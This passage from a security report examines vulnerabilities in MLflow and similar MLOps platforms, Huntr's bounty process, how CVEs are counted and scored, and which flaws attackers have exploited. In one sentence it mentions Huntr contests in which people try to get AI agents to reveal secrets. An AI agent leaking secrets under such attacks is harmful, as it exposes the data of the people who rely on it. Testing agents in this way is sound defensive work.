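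For the bank's fraud team, a hosted tracker is probably safer than a server that one data scientist maintains in their spare time. A leading AI lab has more reason to self-host, because its run records would interest well-funded rivals and foreign governments, and it can afford staff to maintain a tracker on a private network. Self-hosting makes sense for such a lab if it installs critical fixes within days. If it would wait for a quarterly update, a dedicated instance that only accepts connections from approved addresses may be the better choice.

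Any lab can also limit the information it sends to its tracker. It can give runs neutral names, leave code saving off and keep the recipe for each dataset on its own systems, logging only an arbitrary label. An intruder would then learn that mixture 41 worked best but not what was in it. Researchers would have to look up the labels whenever they compared experiments, adding back some of the manual work that trackers are meant to save.

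## Who finds these flaws and what the counts show

Many of the people who found flaws in MLflow hoped for a reward. Until mid-2026, one of the main ways to get one was through Huntr, a programme that paid people for reporting flaws in open source AI software. Huntr's payments and rules influenced which flaws received CVE numbers, so it is risky to judge a platform's security by counting its CVEs.

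### How a report to Huntr became a CVE

Adam Nygate founded Huntr in 2020 as a bounty site for open source software in general. Protect AI bought it in August 2023 and limited it to AI and machine learning. Huntr told maintainers, the people who look after a project's code, that larger bounties would attract better researchers. It had more than 13,000 members by January 2024.

Huntr's *Participation Guidelines*, as they stood in September 2025, describe how a report moved through the system:

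1. A researcher submitted a private report with a proof of concept, a demonstration that the flaw could be exploited.
2. Huntr invited the project's maintainers to confirm or reject it. If they didn't respond, Huntr's staff decided within 45 days.
3. Once someone had confirmed the flaw, Huntr paid the researcher and, where appropriate, assigned a CVE number.
4. The maintainers or the researcher wrote a fix, and Huntr paid whoever supplied it.
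5. Huntr published the report and any CVE 90 days after submission, unless the maintainers asked for more time.

The published entry usually had a severity score, although other databases often gave different ones. Maintainers could also influence whether a CVE appeared. Huntr generally respected their wishes, but could overrule them if a flaw put many users at serious risk.

Huntr's staff would probably mark a report as informational if it concerned a project's test system, a missing limit on login attempts, or an SSRF flaw that revealed little, unless the maintainers asked for a full review. They treated reports about local libraries that load pickles the same way, except where outsiders could upload the pickles over a network. Under these rules, the two critical flaws that auditors found in Kubeflow's test system would probably not have received CVEs, and the flaw HiddenLayer found in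 the Flair library might not have either.

### What Huntr does now

Palo Alto Networks took over Huntr in July 2025 as part of its purchase of Protect AI. In October, it announced that it had finished building Protect AI's technology into its own AI security product (Palo Alto Networks, 2025).

Huntr stopped accepting reports about open source software on June 30, 2026, and locked the remaining reports a month later. Any report it had not finished processing by then stays private and earns no bounty, so some real flaws may be known only to the maintainers and the people who reported them.

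Huntr now runs competitions in which people attack AI agents on systems it controls, and it awards prizes by final ranking. One contest, which closed in September and allowed only human entrants, offered $15,000 for getting three agents to reveal secrets. Huntr still pays for flaws in model file formats, such as a way to hide code in a model file, but a researcher who finds a path traversal flaw in MLflow's server has to report it elsewhere.

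Huntr said a major reason for the change was to relieve maintainers of assessing reports. The Apache Software Foundation, which hosts many open source projects, had already announced in *huntr.com discontinued* that it would no longer accept reports from Huntr because "the volume exploded and the quality imploded". By then, most of the reports it received by any route were partly written with language models, but it found those from Huntr especially careless.

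### The Zero Day Initiative and direct reports

Zero Day Initiative also pays researchers, but gives developers longer to respond. vuln.today's *ZDI-CAN-28192* (2026) lists an MLflow flaw reported on February 5, 2026 with a deadline of June 5, 120 days later, compared with Huntr's 90. The wait can be longer in practice, as with CVE-2026-2033, the flaw in MLflow's handling of artifact paths, which Zero Day Initiative published 197 days after reporting it. The same researcher seems to have found both flaws, as well as the model-creation flaw that the programme published in 2025.

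A researcher can also write to the maintainers directly, often through GitHub's private reporting feature, which Huntr recommended to maintainers as a replacement. GitHub can assign a CVE number, as it did for the MLflow webhook flaw. Fixes can come quickly this way. Kubeflow's developers removed the permission behind the routing flaw the day after ERNW reported it.

Reporting flaws directly to maintainers works less well when they don't reply or don't agree. HiddenLayer waited 69 days for MLflow's maintainers to acknowledge its pickle reports, whereas Huntr's staff would have made their own decision after 45 days. No third party was involved when Gopinath and the maintainers disagreed about whether MLflow's default password was a vulnerability.

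### MLflow's CVEs by year

The security company Corgea had 100 MLflow records in mid-June 2026. Many flaws appear twice because databases each assign their own identifier to the same flaw. For example, OSV lists three other identifiers for the webhook flaw, CVE-2026-64849. Removing 25 repeats and one advisory without a CVE number leaves 74 CVEs. CVELogic lists three more, for a total of 77.

| Year | By date of publication | By year in the CVE number |
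|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 21 | 21 |
| 2024 | 24 | 26 |
| 2025 | 8 | 13 |
| 2026, to early June | 23 | 16 |

The year in a CVE number is usually the year it was reserved, so the second column is closer to when researchers reported the flaws. The fall in 2025 and the jump in 2026 are both smaller in that column because seven CVEs with 2025 numbers weren't published until 2026. CVEs also come out in batches. According to a Chinese-language list of MLflow's CVEs, five of the eight from 2025 appeared on a single day, March 20.

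The 2026 figure has grown since June. Two more SSRF flaws became public in August, and Ecosyste.ms' *Security Advisories for mlflow in pypi* lists six more advisories from October to early December. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Mlflow package* lists another two, which would not appear in a search for the Python package because GitLab filed them under npm, a collection of JavaScript packages. These bring the 2026 total to 33, though some may not have CVE numbers.

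Other totals for MLflow vary widely. RadicalNotion.AI's *lfprojects mlflow Vulnerabilities* reported 78 CVEs in October 2026, while WatchStack reported 134 a month earlier. The higher number probably includes repeats or flaws in other software.

### Why MLflow's count is so high

JFrog counted 38 high and critical CVEs for MLflow in the two years to August 2024. Corgea's records list 40 for the same period, which supports JFrog's figure. JFrog called its count huge and contrasted it with the much lower count for Jenkins, a long-established server for building and testing software. It attributed the difference to MLOps platforms being young and AI experts usually not being security experts.

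That is probably part of the reason. MLflow's developers repeatedly wrote file-path checks that researchers could get around, which suggests inexperience with that kind of flaw. But a CVE count also depends on how hard people look for flaws and how they divide their findings into separate CVEs.

#### Bounties and persistent researchers

stack.watch's *Lfprojects Mlflow* gives dates for 19 MLflow CVEs published in 2023. Thirteen of them appeared between November 16 and December 20, starting about three months after Protect AI relaunched Huntr with larger bounties for AI software. Given Huntr's 90-day schedule, this is roughly when the first results should have appeared. The timing doesn't prove that the bounties caused the increase, but MLflow's code is unlikely to have become so much worse in five weeks.

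Popularity has a similar effect, since researchers get more attention for finding a flaw in software that many companies use. One persistent person can also noticeably change the counts. Snyk credits the user sinon2003 with two of the 2026 CVEs, including the flaw in MLflow Assistant.

#### One weakness, several CVEs

Nine of the 40 high and critical CVEs in Corgea's records are pickle-loading flaws found by HiddenLayer, mostly one for each type of model. Counting the nine as a single weakness would reduce the total to 32 and the 2024 count from 24 to 16, which would be a fall from 2023 instead of a rise.

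Some related flaws should be counted separately. CVE-2026-4137, the flaw in MLflow's temporary folders, followed an earlier one that the developers had only partly fixed, according to NVD. Users had to upgrade twice to be safe, so counting two flaws is reasonable. The same is true of the repeated bypasses of MLflow's file-path checks.

#### Scores that assume an exposed server

A CVSS base score rates a flaw as if the attacker can already reach the vulnerable software, so the flaw gets the same score on a private network as on the open internet.

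Scorers also make different assumptions about the attack. CVE-2025-14287 let someone run commands by putting them in a container name that MLflow received on its command line. A person who can type that name can normally run commands anyway, so the danger is mainly in automated systems that pass along a name supplied by an outsider. Corgea lists the flaw at 7.5, CVELogic at 8.8 and the Chinese-language list at 9.8.

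Sometimes the difference in severity ratings determines whether a flaw belongs in a count like JFrog's. GitLab's *CVE-2026-2651* (2026) describes how MLflow failed to check permissions when users uploaded large files in parts, so one user could overwrite another's models. CVELogic lists a score of 9.0, but Snyk's *Missing Authorization Affecting mlflow package, versions [,3.10.0)* (2026) rates the flaw as medium.

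#### What a low count may mean

The comparison with Jenkins depends partly on where each project keeps its code. Jenkins has many separate plugins with their own CVEs, while MLflow includes its model loaders and most of its cloud connections in one package. A count that left out the plugins would understate Jenkins's flaws relative to MLflow's.

A low count may also mean that few people have looked, as Kubeflow's audit suggested. Hosted services are even harder to compare. Huntr accepted only flaws demonstrated on self-hosted software, so nobody could earn a bounty from it for a flaw in W&B's cloud service.

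### How many flaws attackers use

More than 100,000 vulnerabilities across all software were on record for 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI and that the share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

If attackers used a steady 1.4% of flaws, the number used in attacks would still grow with the total, from fewer than 700 of the flaws from 2025 to about 1,400 of those from 2026. Defenders also have to sort through twice as many entries to find the ones that matter.

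RadicalNotion.AI counted 78 CVEs in MLflow, of which one, or 1.3%, is in CISA's KEV catalogue. That share is close to the average, though a single case is too few to establish a rate.

Public exploit code is a poor guide to which flaws attackers will choose. RadicalNotion.AI reports public exploits for 72 of the 78 flaws, but Huntr asked for a demonstration with every report and later published the reports. WatchStack reports exploit code for only six MLflow flaws, so the two sites evidently use different definitions.

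Three flaws in MLOps software have strong public evidence of exploitation:

- CVE-2026-64849, the MLflow webhook flaw, which attackers began using in August 2026
- CVE-2023-48022, the missing login on Ray's job service, which attackers have used since September 2023
- CVE-2025-62593, the Ray flaw that let a malicious web page run commands on a developer's laptop

The only public evidence of attacks using CVE-2026-2652, the MLflow login bypass, is the attempts CrowdSec recorded. There seem to be no public reports of attacks using the ClearML, Weave or Kubeflow flaws.

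Attackers could exploit all four of these flaws without an account. A team deciding what to fix could therefore sensibly start by checking which flaws need no login, although attackers have apparently ignored many other MLflow flaws of this kind.

Records of exploitation tend to undercount attacks on obscure software, because a security company usually has to know what an attack looks like before it can count it, and few companies write detection rules for such software. An intruder who used a ClearML flaw inside one company's network might leave no public trace.

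### The maintainers' workload

MLflow's developers have often fixed flaws quickly once they accepted them. They released the fix for the prompt-tag flaw ten days after the report. For the webhook flaw, GitHub reserved a CVE number on July 20, 2026, Snyk dates the fixed version, 3.15.0, to July 31, and the CVE entry appeared on August 17. A team that upgraded as soon as 3.15.0 was released was protected before the first recorded attacks.

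Even a false report takes work, because someone has to set up the affected version, try to reproduce the attack and decide whether it matters. If the flaw is real, someone also has to write and test a fix. Huntr described maintainers as often working alone or in small groups of volunteers. It paid them for fixing flaws but not for rejecting false reports, and those payments stopped when the programme ended.

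MLflow is better placed than most projects because Databricks has a commercial interest in it. Even so, Snyk listed 1,468 open issues and 611 proposed changes awaiting a decision in October 2026. Most of these probably have nothing to do with security, but they take up the time of the people who also handle security reports.

Frequent releases also make work for administrators. MLflow had nine between June 1 and October 13, about one every 17 days. Upgrading doesn't clear every warning. Snyk still listed 11 high-severity flaws in version 3.17.1. Most of them are probably the pickle-loading flaws, for which MLflow offers optional restrictions.

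Administrators can't always tell from release notes which upgrades are urgent. When ClearML changed its cookie setting, probably to fix the forged-request flaw, it listed the change in its notes but didn't mention the CVE. Developers sometimes leave out such details to avoid helping attackers before users have upgraded. But attackers can find the change in open source code anyway, while an administrator who reads only the notes sees no reason to hurry.

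Sources can disagree about which version fixed a flaw. EIP lists 3.10.0 as the version that fixed the flaw in MLflow Assistant, but Snyk's *Origin Validation Error Affecting mlflow package, versions [3.9.0,3.11.0rc1)* (2026) recommends 3.11.0rc1 or later. The later version is the safer choice for a team that can't check the code.
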